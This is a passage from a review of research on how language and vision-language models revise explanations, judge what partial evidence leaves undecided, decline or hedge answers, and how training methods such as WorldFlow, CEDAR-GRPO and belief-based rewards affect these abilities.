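So anchoring can happen even when the evidence is decisive and the model needs no outside knowledge, but it varies greatly between models and between kinds of problem. Letting Qwen3-32B reason at length before answering almost eliminated anchoring. Models might also have revised more often in AbductionBench's staged episodes if they had reasoned at length. Salimi and colleagues switched such reasoning off in those episodes, or set it to the minimum for Gemini-3.8-Flash, where it can't be switched off.

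Sadhu and colleagues also asked models whether each new fact strengthened or weakened the conclusion. When a fact undermined a conclusion that GPT-5-mini had accepted, the model correctly labelled the fact as weakening in 95% of cases but gave the right new answer in only 20%. Llama-3.1-70B did much the same (85% and 15%). These models could apparently classify the evidence without using it to revise their answers. But the labels were not very stable, since Gemma-4-31B's accuracy at labelling these facts fell from 97% to 26% when the researchers asked for the label before the answer.

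These problems test defeasible reasoning without abduction, because the rules determine each answer and the model doesn't have to explain anything. Revising an explanation is harder, since the model has to find a new one. AbductionBench offers some evidence that finding an explanation is hard. On ART, the story test, accuracy averaged 84.5% when models chose an explanation and 38.2% when they wrote one. On e-CARE, a test of everyday causes, the averages were 82.8% and 47.5%.

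Guessing accounts for part of the drop on ART. A model that knows the answer to 69% of two-option questions and guesses the rest will score 84.5%, so it is fairer to compare 69% with 38%. A considerable gap probably remains even after allowing for sound explanations that the judge rejected. The cyberattack cases resemble the harder task because the model has to come up with the group's name itself.

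It is unclear whether reasoning would help models revise an explanation. In AbductionBench's single-round tasks, writing out the reasoning before answering raised Qwen-3.5-4B's score on a logic dataset from 13% to 68%, but lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's score for proposing mechanisms in materials research from 77% to 65%.

### Do longer investigations ask worse questions?

In five of AbductionBench's datasets, the model has to gather evidence itself. In four, it questions a patient or orders tests to reach a diagnosis, and in the fifth it looks for the cause of a fault in a cloud computing system. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored highest on VivaBench, a simulated medical oral exam, with 58%. It also scored highest on the cloud faults, but with only 10%, and four of the eight models found none of the causes.

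Another AI model judged whether each question or test was relevant to the true answer. The share judged relevant fell as episodes went on, from 52% to 25% for Gemini-3.8-Flash and from 37% to 18% for GPT-5.6-Luna. These figures would fall even if no investigation got worse. Suppose half the cases are easy, with 60% of the questions relevant throughout, and end after five questions. The other half are hard, with 20% relevant throughout, and last for ten. The average is then 40% for the first five questions and 20% for the next five, because only the hard cases are left. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that this effect explains part of the decline. Comparing early and late questions within episodes of the same length would show how much of the decline it explains.

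Episodes that opened with a relevant question or test ended with the right answer 39.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the others. A model that already suspects the right disease will both ask about it and name it, so a good first question may be more a sign of knowledge than a cause of success. In Huang and colleagues' text problems, models often recovered from a poor first question if the second was useful.

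Judging questions by their relevance to the true answer can also undervalue useful ones. If the dog spilled the water in the kitchen, asking whether the window was open helps rule out rain, but a judge who knows about the dog may consider the question irrelevant.

Several design choices make AbductionBench's multi-round results less certain than its single-round ones. Each model ran each episode once, and with 50 cases per dataset, the margin of error on a score can reach 14 points. Salimi and colleagues spot-checked the AI judge but did not measure its accuracy systematically. GPT-4o-mini played the patient or examiner in three of the four medical datasets. In the fourth, DDXPlus, a text search picked the replies from a recorded questionnaire. The small Gemma-4-E2B scored 44% on DDXPlus, against 22% for Gemini-3.8-Flash. Some of that surprising difference may come from how well each model's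 wording suited the search.

### The same picture in pieces

A visual test from September 2026 includes the comparison missing from the cyberattack cases. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) split 93 pictures into layers, one for the background and one for each object. In a kitchen scene, for example, one layer might show only the dog and another only its bowl. The layers keep their original positions, so stacking them restores the picture. The researchers then asked 300 questions about the pictures and varied how the models saw the pictures.

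| What the model sees | Eleven open models | GPT-5.6-Luna | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 60% | 69% | 86% |
| All layers in one turn | 42% | 64% | 85% |
| One new layer per turn | 32% | 62% | 84% |
| One new layer per turn, with earlier layers repeated | 42% | 64% | 84% |
| One new layer per turn, then the whole picture | 66% | 69% | 86% |

For the open models (3 to 32 billion parameters), breaking up the picture lowered scores by 19 points, and spreading the layers over several turns lowered them by another 10. Without the second row, readers could easily attribute the whole drop to the conversation.

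The last two rows are evidence against anchoring here. The model replies after every layer, and its replies stay in the conversation. Repeating the earlier layers recovered all the accuracy lost to staging, and adding the whole picture at the end brought accuracy slightly above the first row. Neither change should have helped much if the model were stuck on its early answers. The open models seem to have had more trouble using layers from earlier turns than giving up earlier answers. They also did better when the layers that mattered came last (41%) than when they came first (27%), the opposite of what should happen if they gave their first evidence too much weight.

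Open models most often committed to an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and only 39% of those answers were right, compared with 46% or 47% in each of the next three fifths. But accuracy was also low, at 40%, for answers given in the last fifth, so timing alone may not explain the lower accuracy of early answers.

GPT-5.6-Luna took both this test and AbductionBench. On this test, its score was only two points lower when it received the layers one by one instead of together. This makes it less likely that its poor results on the cyberattacks came from receiving evidence turn by turn, and more plausible that they came from missing knowledge or uninformative evidence. But the tasks are very different. Teja and colleagues asked about things like the number and position of objects, and the early layers usually leave the answer open instead of suggesting a wrong one. In the pillow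 video, by contrast, the beginning and the aftermath support an explanation that the middle then disproves.

More than a third of the correct answers also came before the layer that contained the evidence. A model that guesses correctly at the start and keeps its answer isn't penalized, so final accuracy can make it look as if the model used evidence it didn't need.

*The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers a clearer case of revision. The researchers divided each of 150 aerial and satellite images into nine regions and asked a model where a target was likely to be. They then showed it a close-up of one region. When the close-up contained the target, the model shifted its estimate strongly towards that region. When it didn't, the model mostly dropped the region and spread its estimate over the others. This revision is sensible but easy, because a single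 close-up settles whether the target is in that region and the list of possible regions is complete from the start.

Harder visual tests of revision are scarce. *When History Helps and Hurts* (2026) compares existing multi-turn tests by whether they include changing information and whether they have a control that supplies the same input directly. The visual tests MMDU and MultiVerse have neither. Teja and colleagues include the control, but the evidence in their test doesn't overturn earlier conclusions.

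The videos in *Black Swan* could supply both. In one conversation, a model would write an explanation after seeing the beginning, then keep or replace it after seeing the aftermath and again after seeing the event. A second copy would see the whole video at once. The annotators have already worked through the same stages, so their records show how many explanations a person drops at each one.

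## Do models know what partial views leave undecided?

To revise an explanation sensibly, a model has to identify which alternatives its evidence leaves open. Humanity's Sixth Sense touches on this with its picture of a heap of debris, which doesn't show what caused the heap. *Seeing Parts, Reasoning about Worlds* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldScope, a test devoted to this ability. Its questions are about computer-generated pictures of tabletops, usually with part of the table out of sight.

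### Every table that fits the picture

Suppose a picture shows two cups on a table, with a cereal box hiding the back corner. The corner has room for two more cups, so the table could have two, three or four cups, and the picture would look the same in each case.

A claim is settled if it is true in every complete scene compatible with the pictures, or false in every one. Otherwise it is undecided.

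| Claim | If there are two cups | If three | If four | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two cups | holds | holds | holds | settled (true) |
| Exactly one cup | fails | fails | fails | settled (false) |
| Exactly two cups | holds | fails | fails | undecided |

In symbols, let Ω(S) be the set of complete scenes compatible with the pictures S. Another picture, v, can rule scenes out but can't bring any back:

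Ω(S ∪ {v}) ⊆ Ω(S)

A settled claim therefore stays settled, unlike an abductive conclusion.

A picture taken from behind the box could settle the third claim, that there are exactly two cups, by showing whether the hidden corner holds another. A close-up of the two visible cups would not help, however sharp, because the corner would still be hidden. The model also has to recognise the same cup from different angles, or it might count two pictures of two cups as four cups.

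Wang and colleagues generated the scenes in a simulator, so a program can work out the answers. It counts the distinct objects of a given kind that at least one picture shows clearly, then checks whether another would fit in the unseen area. A narrow hidden strip might conceal a pen but not a laptop. The count is exact if no more would fit, and otherwise the program sets no upper limit. This is a simplification, because if two cups are visible, "fewer than fifty cups" would be undecided even when the hidden corner is too small for 48 more.

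### Ten tasks

The test has 5,000 questions, 500 for each of ten tasks. The table shows the percentage that three general-purpose models got exactly right.

| What the model must do | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a claim is true, false or undecided | 40 | 33 | 31 |
| Compare several claims with the evidence | 30 | 24 | 10 |
| Choose the strongest claim the pictures support | 55 | 28 | 31 |
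| Choose an extra view that settles a claim | 33 | 35 | 9 |
| Sort the views into necessary and redundant ones | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Choose the order of views that settles a claim soonest | 38 | 49 | 55 |
| Find the smallest set of views that settles a claim | 21 | 15 | 8 |
| Choose the extra view that confirms the most objects | 55 | 50 | 31 |
| Find the first view in a series that raises the count | 74 | 68 | 41 |
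| Give the fullest answer the pictures support | 24 | 28 | 26 |
| **All questions** | **37.4** | **33.6** | **24.3** |

As an example of the tasks about views, suppose the hidden corner is empty and three more cameras are available. Camera A shows the left half of the corner, camera B shows the right half, and camera C shows only the front of the table. No single camera is enough to tell whether there are exactly two cups, but A and B together are, so they form the smallest sufficient set and C is redundant. A fourth camera looking straight down into the corner would be enough on its own.

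Exact matching makes some of these scores hard to interpret. Several tasks require a complete set of views, and a model that leaves one out gets no credit. A model that judged each of four views correctly 80% of the time would get all four right on 41% of questions. Claude Opus 5 did better than the other two models at ordering views but scored 9% at choosing a view that settles a claim. Both tasks depend on knowing what each view would reveal, so the 9% probably reflects incomplete or badly formatted answers as well as poor reasoning.

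This problem affects judgments of a single claim much less, because there are only three possible answers and guessing would score 33%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did no better than that. Qwen3.8-Max scored 46%, the best of any model without WorldScope training. These results are the clearest signs that the models could not distinguish settled claims from undecided ones, though they don't show whether the models claimed too much or too little. Some errors may also come from overlooking an object. A control that described in words what each picture shows and hides would help separate the two causes.

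The comparison has no human score either. Reviewers checked every candidate question and kept 97.2%, so people can presumably answer those questions given enough time.

### What WorldFlow adds

Wang and colleagues also trained two versions of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. One learned only from 1.2 million WorldScope questions with their answers. The other used WorldFlow, a method that adds a record of what each combination of pictures has shown. The test questions include 2,000 from room structures that also appear in the training data and 3,000 from new ones.

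| Qwen3.5-9B | All questions | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.1% | 17.2% | 13.6% |
| Trained on questions | 39.5% | 45.3% | 35.6% |
| Trained with WorldFlow | 64.3% | 85.2% | 50.4% |

For every combination of the pictures, WorldFlow merges repeated sightings of the same object and uses a four-by-four grid to estimate how much of the table those pictures cover. The language model receives a summary of each combination along with the pictures and the question. WorldFlow also trains on 4,800 groups of three scenes that look identical from one camera but contain different hidden objects. The task is to identify which of the three scenes a further picture rules out.

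The untrained score somewhat understates the model's ability. The model got 0% at sorting necessary from redundant views because none of its answers had a usable format. But both trained versions had learned the format, so formatting can't explain the 25-point gap between them. A better image encoder can't explain it either, because Wang and colleagues left the encoder unchanged. The encoded images must have contained useful information that training on questions alone did not teach the model to use.

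WorldFlow's extra record helped the model, but so did extra information from the simulator about object positions and camera coverage. On new rooms, letting the model compare combinations of pictures raised accuracy from about 36% to 46%, and the groups of lookalike scenes raised it to 50%.

WorldFlow's lead over the model trained only on questions shrank from 40 points in familiar rooms to 15 in new ones. When judging single claims in new rooms, WorldFlow scored 48% and the other model scored 34%, about the same as guessing.

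One weakness is in how WorldFlow combines views. If two pictures cover shares C₁ and C₂ of a grid cell, it estimates their joint coverage as

1 − (1 − C₁)(1 − C₂).

Two pictures that each cover 60% of a cell therefore count as covering 84%. That is reasonable if they show unrelated parts of the cell, but two copies of the same picture would cover only 60%.

### Undecided claims can be probable

WorldScope tests deduction more than abduction, because it scores what follows from the pictures rather than which explanation is best. If people rarely put cups behind cereal boxes, "exactly two cups" might be 95% probable, but WorldScope would still count it as undecided. By the same standard, a wet street does not prove that it rained, and a model that stated only proven claims would never offer an explanation.

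Sound abduction still requires knowing what is undecided. A reasoner needs this knowledge to keep the right alternatives in mind, choose evidence that separates them, and judge when to stop. In GuessBench, models often stopped at the wrong time.

The scenes are also narrow, with 38 kinds of everyday object on tables and no people or events to explain. *CrossView* (2026) gives some evidence that the difficulty extends beyond simulated tabletops. It tests models on views from several cameras in driving, surveillance and robotics, and even the strongest models did particularly poorly at counting across cameras and identifying the most informative one. *VB* (2026) applies a similar three-way judgement to single images, where the model must label a claim visibly true or visibly false, or abstain.

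### Noticing that another view is needed

WorldScope questions about which extra view would settle a claim reveal that the current views are not enough. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice this without being told. In some of their simulated scenes, the camera is closer to one of two objects, such as chairs, so the nearer one looks bigger even if it isn't.

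When asked to pick the most informative of five views, GPT-5.4 was right 70.9% of the time. In a combined task, it first saw only the misleading view and could pass either by comparing the sizes correctly or by saying that it couldn't tell and then choosing the informative view. It passed 28.5% of the time.

GPT-5.4 followed the misleading appearance in 61% of cases and answered that it couldn't tell in only 17%. The published figures imply that it picked the right view in about three-quarters of that 17%. Its main problem was therefore failing to identify when it needed another view. The combined scores need some caution, because InternVL3-8B scored 0% even though it compared the sizes correctly in 29% of cases, and those answers should have counted.

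The researchers also tested objects that were at least 95% hidden. In this part of the test, GPT-4o recognised 64% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 21% for GPT-5.4, but it answered only 44% of the answerable ones correctly, compared with 59% for GPT-5.4. A model can score higher on unanswerable questions simply because it declines to answer more often.

### Declining to answer

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) studied this trade-off with MM-AQA, a test of 2,079 samples. Of these, 553 come from university-level exam questions with images, and 1,526 from questions about long documents. The researchers made 942 samples unanswerable, for example by covering part of an image, hiding pages, changing numbers or rewriting the question.

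The table shows how many of the unanswerable questions each model declined. The ordinary prompt did not mention declining. The strong prompt told the model to answer only if it was "super confident" and warned that mistakes would send the user to prison.

| Model | Exams, ordinary prompt | Exams, strong prompt | Documents, ordinary prompt | Documents, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 42% | 17% | 71% |
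| GPT-5 | 5% | 37% | 2% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4% | 18% | 4% | 38% |

With the strong prompt, the models were selective about which questions they declined. On documents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 71% of the unanswerable questions but, by the published totals, only about 9% of the answerable ones. Having a second copy of the model check each answer hurt performance on answerable questions more. On exam questions with the ordinary prompt, this check raised the share of unanswerable questions that Claude declined to 83% but lowered its accuracy on answerable ones from 61% to 38%.

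Madhusudhan and colleagues stress that no set-up scored above 65% on both answerable and unanswerable questions. Much of that limit is due to the difficulty of the questions, since no model got more than about 68% of the answerable ones right even with the ordinary prompt. They estimated human performance from other tests rather than measuring it.

How often models declined to answer depended heavily on the kind of gap. With the strong prompt and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 86% of document questions when the researchers removed the evidence, but only 38% when they added a contradictory note. On exam questions, it declined 79% when the rewritten question no longer made sense for the image, but 26% when the question was intact and parts of the image were missing. The researchers conclude that models decline when a gap is obvious and otherwise try to work around it.

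Answering despite a gap isn't always a mistake. In MM-AQA, the contradictory notes appear alongside the intact original evidence, so a reader could reasonably decide that a note is wrong and answer from the document. MM-AQA counts this abductive inference as a failure.

### Gaps in ordinary photographs

Covered images and blank cells can also reveal which questions are unanswerable. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, examined an older test that blanked out cells in tables and found that a simple program could identify the unanswerable items from the images alone with more than 99% accuracy. They built a new test from unedited photographs and removed questions whose wording revealed whether they were answerable.

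When He and Chen simply asked three closed models to answer the questions, the models declined only 16% of the unanswerable ones. When asked instead whether each question was answerable, the models identified 95% of the unanswerable ones but also rejected 32% of the answerable ones, so part of the improvement came from saying "no" more often.

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) provides stronger evidence that models can make the distinction. It uses pairs of simulated videos in which a single change, such as a wall in front of a collision, makes the outcome impossible to determine. It also includes questions that no video could answer. With a prompt that allowed "I don't know", Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer 83% of the unanswerable items, up from 30%, and only 4% of the answerable ones.

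Both teams could also predict fairly well from the internal activity of open models whether a question was answerable. They conclude that this activity reflects missing evidence but the models' answers usually don't. Scores without such a prompt may also be low because a direct question suggests that the user wants an answer, even a guess.

### Guesses that a clue supports

Abduction most often calls for a guess presented as a guess, but tests that accept only an answer or a refusal leave out that response. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes it in ClueProbe, a test of 1,721 questions about ordinary videos. In one video, a worker scrapes a patch of floor next to some finished flooring, and the question is what work comes next. The video doesn't show the next step, but the finished flooring suggests an answer.

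The researchers labelled 429 questions like this "guessable". The models drew reasonable conclusions but stated them as facts. GPT-6.1 Terra gave an answer that fitted the clue for 86% of the questions, but it presented a fitting answer as a guess only 3% of the time. The figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash were 82% and 2%.

A prompt that offered a choice between answering, guessing and declining helped GPT-6.1 Terra most. With that prompt, the model made suitable guesses on 50% of the guessable questions and declined 20%. Gemini 3.8 Flash made suitable guesses on 24% and declined 35%, so it often withheld a conclusion that the clue supported. A test like MM-AQA might give credit for those refusals.

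ClueProbe also shows why blank inputs are a poor substitute for real inputs that lack the answer. Without being offered the option to decline, GPT-6.1 Terra declined 73% of questions about a blank video, but only 40% of a sample of questions about real videos that didn't show the answer. With no video, it declined 5% of the unanswerable questions. Refusals can also vary with the type of question. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), Gemma-4-31B received questions without their images and declined 293 of 300 about spatial relations, but only 21 of 700 about counting.

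ClueProbe's standard for a guess is fairly loose, since any expression of uncertainty counts. A model that says "probably" gets the same credit whether the clue makes its answer 55% or 95% likely.

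## Can training close the gap?

Some of these weaknesses shrink with training. In GuessBench, Liu and colleagues found that models trained to think before responding identified more targets, and Wang and colleagues found that WorldFlow improved scores by 25 points over training on questions alone. But a model that does better on the kind of task it practised may have learned only the answer format, the usual answers or the wording that scores well. Results on tasks it wasn't trained on are more informative.

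### Filtering explanations and picturing the event

AbductiveMLLM, the model that Chang and colleagues trained to describe hidden events in videos, adds two parts to the open model Qwen2-VL-7B.

The first part supplies candidate explanations. GPT-4o-mini reads captions of the visible events, without seeing the video, and proposes what the missing event might be. A filter then turns the events before the gap, the events after it and each candidate into lists of numbers, and computes

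score = similarity(before + candidate, after).

A man on a running horse plus "he falls off" should come close to a man lying hurt on the ground. The three best candidates go into the model's prompt. To train the filter, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write wrong candidates that fit the context but differed in meaning from the true event. The filter therefore learns to reject some plausible explanations just because they aren't what happened.

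The second part is an image generator, which learns to produce the missing scene from the visible events and the language model's internal representation of its answer. The two parts train together, so the generator's errors also change the language model. The language model still writes the answer, and nobody scores the generated images.

The table gives CIDEr scores for word overlap.

| Model | Visual Abductive Reasoning | Cooking videos |
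|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, no extra training | 29.3 | 35.8 |
| Trained on the dataset | 50.8 | 68.4 |
| Trained, with filtered candidates | 53.6 | – |
| Trained, with image generation | 55.0 | – |
| AbductiveMLLM (both) | 57.0 | 77.7 |
| Humans | 147.8 | – |

On both datasets, ordinary training accounts for 78% of AbductiveMLLM's gain over the original model. Much of that share may come from the model learning the annotators' style. On BERTScore, which compares meaning more than exact wording, AbductiveMLLM's two added parts raised the trained model's score only from 36.0 to 36.8, while humans scored 40.6.

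The benefit also depends on the number of candidates. Three candidates raised CIDEr from 55.0 to 57.0, but one, six or ten lowered it to between 53.7 and 54.9. The researchers compared these settings on the test set, so three may have scored best partly by chance.

AbductiveMLLM is trained and tested only on single-round tasks. Both datasets also come with their own training videos, so the gains are not evidence that the training transfers to other kinds of abduction, let alone to seeking evidence.

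### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, tested transfer directly, though only in text. They used reinforcement learning to train four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on problems that involved choosing or producing a hypothesis. They then tested the models on 11 other tasks. The reward for each response was

R = (correctness + coverage + direction) / 3.

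Correctness is 1 or 0. Coverage is the share of the observed details that the written reasoning addresses. Direction is 1 if the reasoning goes from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it starts from an assumed explanation and works backwards, and 0.5 if it is mixed. Another language model judges coverage and direction.

Suppose a problem mentions a wet street, dry roofs and a dry gutter, and the right answer is that a cleaning truck wet the street. A model that assumes it was the truck and mentions only the street earns (1 + 0.33 + 0) / 3 = 0.44. A model that works through all three details and wrongly concludes that it rained earns (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. A wrong answer that looks careful can therefore earn a higher reward than a right one.

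Accuracy still improved on every task. The average gain was 7.4 points over the original models and 2.7 points over models rewarded only for correct answers. However, the largest gains, of 24 to 31 points, came from murder stories with two suspects each, where random guessing would score 50%. The original models scored 20% to 26% on these stories, probably because they often failed to give a usable answer. After training they scored 47% to 57%, which is close to guessing.

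Without the murder stories, the average gain is about 5.4 points. Salimi and colleagues included four tasks that don't require abduction as controls, and these gained 5.7 points, slightly more than the remaining tasks. Much of the improvement may therefore be in general reasoning or answering. But the choice of training problems mattered. When the researchers trained two of the models on a similar number of general reasoning problems, average accuracy fell by 0.8 and 1.7 points.

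After training, the one model whose reasoning the researchers analysed also considered more alternatives and ruled out more of them. The researchers caution that a language model made these judgements too, so the trained model may partly have learned to write what such judges rate highly. They also leave open whether the gains extend to interactive tasks.

### Practice at asking questions

In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a text model, Llama-3.1-8B, on ten kinds of interactive game, including *Twenty Questions*, *Battleship*, *Mastermind* and murder mysteries. The model played each game many times. The researchers paired its quickest win with a worse attempt and trained the model first to imitate the wins, then to prefer them to the worse attempts. Its success rate, averaged over the ten kinds of game, rose by 47% of its original value.

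To measure transfer, Tajwar and colleagues left out one kind of game at a time and trained the model on the others. In one game, the model gets 20 tries on options with unknown payout rates and then has to name the best one. Training on the other nine kinds of game raised its success rate from 42% to 62%, though the test used only one version of the problem. On *Mastermind*, where the model works out a code from feedback on its guesses, training on the other games barely helped. The researchers expect transfer to be uneven and acknowledge that performance on some new games may not improve, or may even get worse.

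This method treats a winning game as good throughout, including any useless questions in it. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, instead reward individual questions. After each reply, they measure the probability b that the model assigns to the hidden answer. The reward for turn t is

r = outcome + 0.1 × max(log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁, 0) − penalties.

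The outcome term rewards winning, and the penalties discourage long games and repeated or badly formed questions. In the kitchen example, suppose the hidden answer is the dog's bowl and the model's probabilities are accurate.

| Check | Probability of the dog's bowl | Change in log | Belief reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clock | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Is the water soapy? (no) | 0.30 → 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.069 |
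| Which wall? (left) | 0.60 → 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.051 |

Averaged over the four causes, the change in log probability equals the information in the reply. As a first question, the soap check yields 1 bit and the wall check 0.88, so the more useful question earns a higher reward without anyone having to grade it.

The reward ignores falls in b because training was less stable when they counted. As a result, if b falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and then returns to 0.6, the model earns 0.069 for the recovery despite making no overall progress. The model would also earn the full reward for a lucky guess, since asking "Was it the dog?" immediately would raise b from 0.3 to 1.

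Auzina and colleagues trained small text models only on *Twenty Questions*. The 4-billion-parameter model found 33.7% of new secret words (35.7% in another of the paper's tables), compared with 24.4% after training on outcomes alone and 13.3% before reinforcement learning. The next table shows its lead in success rate, in percentage points, over the model trained on outcomes alone.

| Game | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
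|---|---|---|
| *Twenty Questions* (trained) | 8.3 | 9.4 |
| *Guess My City* (new) | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| Customer service (new) | 5.1 | 11.1 |
| Murder mystery (new) | 24.5 | 28.5 |

This is better evidence of transfer than a gain on *Twenty Questions* alone, though the new games also consist of questions and replies. In one customer service game, a car shakes when idling. The belief-trained model asked about the oil, spark plugs, fuel and transmission before finding the worn engine mount with its tenth question. The model trained on outcomes alone spent most of its 20 questions on the make of the car, while the simulated customer kept switching its answer between Honda and Toyota.

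The murder mysteries are less convincing as tests of whether a model asks good questions. In one published game, the belief-trained model's first message said little more than that it planned to inspect the study. The reply already mentioned a stained cloth in the cleaning cupboard and a journal entry about the housekeeper, who was the murderer. When replies reveal this much, a model can win by interpreting the clues well, even if its questions are poor.

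### The same idea with pictures

Researchers have begun applying these methods to vision-language models. *Vision-Zero* (2025) trains them through a game in which players give clues about their pictures and try to identify the spy, whose picture is different. The closest visual counterpart to the belief reward is RLVB, from *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026).

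In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The model has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so cups 2 and 4 are equally likely. The simulator tracks which answers the evidence still allows, and RLVB compares the model's next action with that of a teacher program that uses the exact probabilities. Lifting cup 2 scores 0.00, while answering "cup 4" scores −7.42 even if the cylinder is there. Unlike the reward that Auzina and colleagues used, RLVB's reward never gives credit for a lucky guess.

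Sin and colleagues tested three vision-language models on three benchmarks, two of which were not used in training. Their training raised scores in all nine model-benchmark pairs, by 17.1% on average, whereas training on outcomes alone lowered them on average. The share of episodes in which a model answered with sufficient evidence rose from 8% to 51% on one benchmark, 0.4% to 12% on another, and 36% to 74% on the third.

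Before each action, the models listed the answers they still considered possible. On turns when the evidence was insufficient and the list still had several answers, the untrained models answered anyway 3% to 68% of the time, while the trained models did so at most 2.2% of the time. Training mainly taught the models when to stop gathering evidence and answer. The trained models did not choose more informative actions, and their answers were no more accurate when based on the same amount of evidence.

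Another experiment suggests that reading can improve too. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in four environments. After reinforcement learning, the image encoder contained about the same information, but the language model used it better and answered questions about the scene more accurately.

RLVB needs a simulator that can list every possible answer and determine which ones the evidence rules out, and no such list exists for a photograph of a puddle. The evidence in RLVB's tasks also eliminates answers outright, as in GuessBench.

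De Min and colleagues used a simpler reward that doesn't require exact probabilities. They trained two vision-language models to ask a user for a better view, using rough sketches and tightly cropped photographs. A correct answer earned 1 point, a valid request 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and anything else 0. If a request earns 0.75, asking pays whenever the model's chance of being right is below 75%. With that reward, Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved as follows:

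| Average accuracy | Before | After | With a clear image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trained scenarios | 7% | 48% | 81% |
| Five new scenarios | 13% | 35% | 81% |

The gain on new scenarios was about half the gain on trained ones, and it varied by scenario. Accuracy rose from 12% to 56% on videos that begin at an uninformative moment, but from 0% to 14% on objects hidden behind blocks, even though the model recognised all of these objects in a clear view. When the reward for a request equalled the reward for a correct answer, Qwen2.5-VL-3B made about 15 requests per item and seldom answered correctly.

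### What would show a general skill

When training raises a model's score on a visual test, part of the gain may not come from better use of the images. In *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), researchers trained models on geometry problems after replacing every diagram with a grey rectangle. When tested with the real diagrams, the models still showed about half the usual training gain at 3 billion parameters and nearly four-fifths at 7 billion. Researchers who claim to teach visual investigation should include this control.

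Broad transfer is also likely to be modest at first. In *Trace*, Alam (2026) trained two vision-language models on 1,000 kinds of generated visual tasks, and their average scores on 24 outside benchmarks rose by 3.5 and 4.1 points.

To test convincingly for a general skill, researchers could train a model on puzzles like the cups and then give it a different kind of problem, such as the kitchen puddle. The model would start with a close-up, choose its own views, and state its explanation and confidence after each one, without being given a list of causes. Researchers could compare it with a copy trained on the same puzzles with the replies shuffled, which could learn the format but not how to use the evidence.

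The trained model should choose more informative views than the copy and revise its explanation more often when the evidence counts against it. It should also stop earlier when another view would add little, and keep looking longer when the cause is still unclear. Giving both models the same preselected views would test whether the trained one also draws better conclusions. No published study seems to test all of this in a vision-language model.
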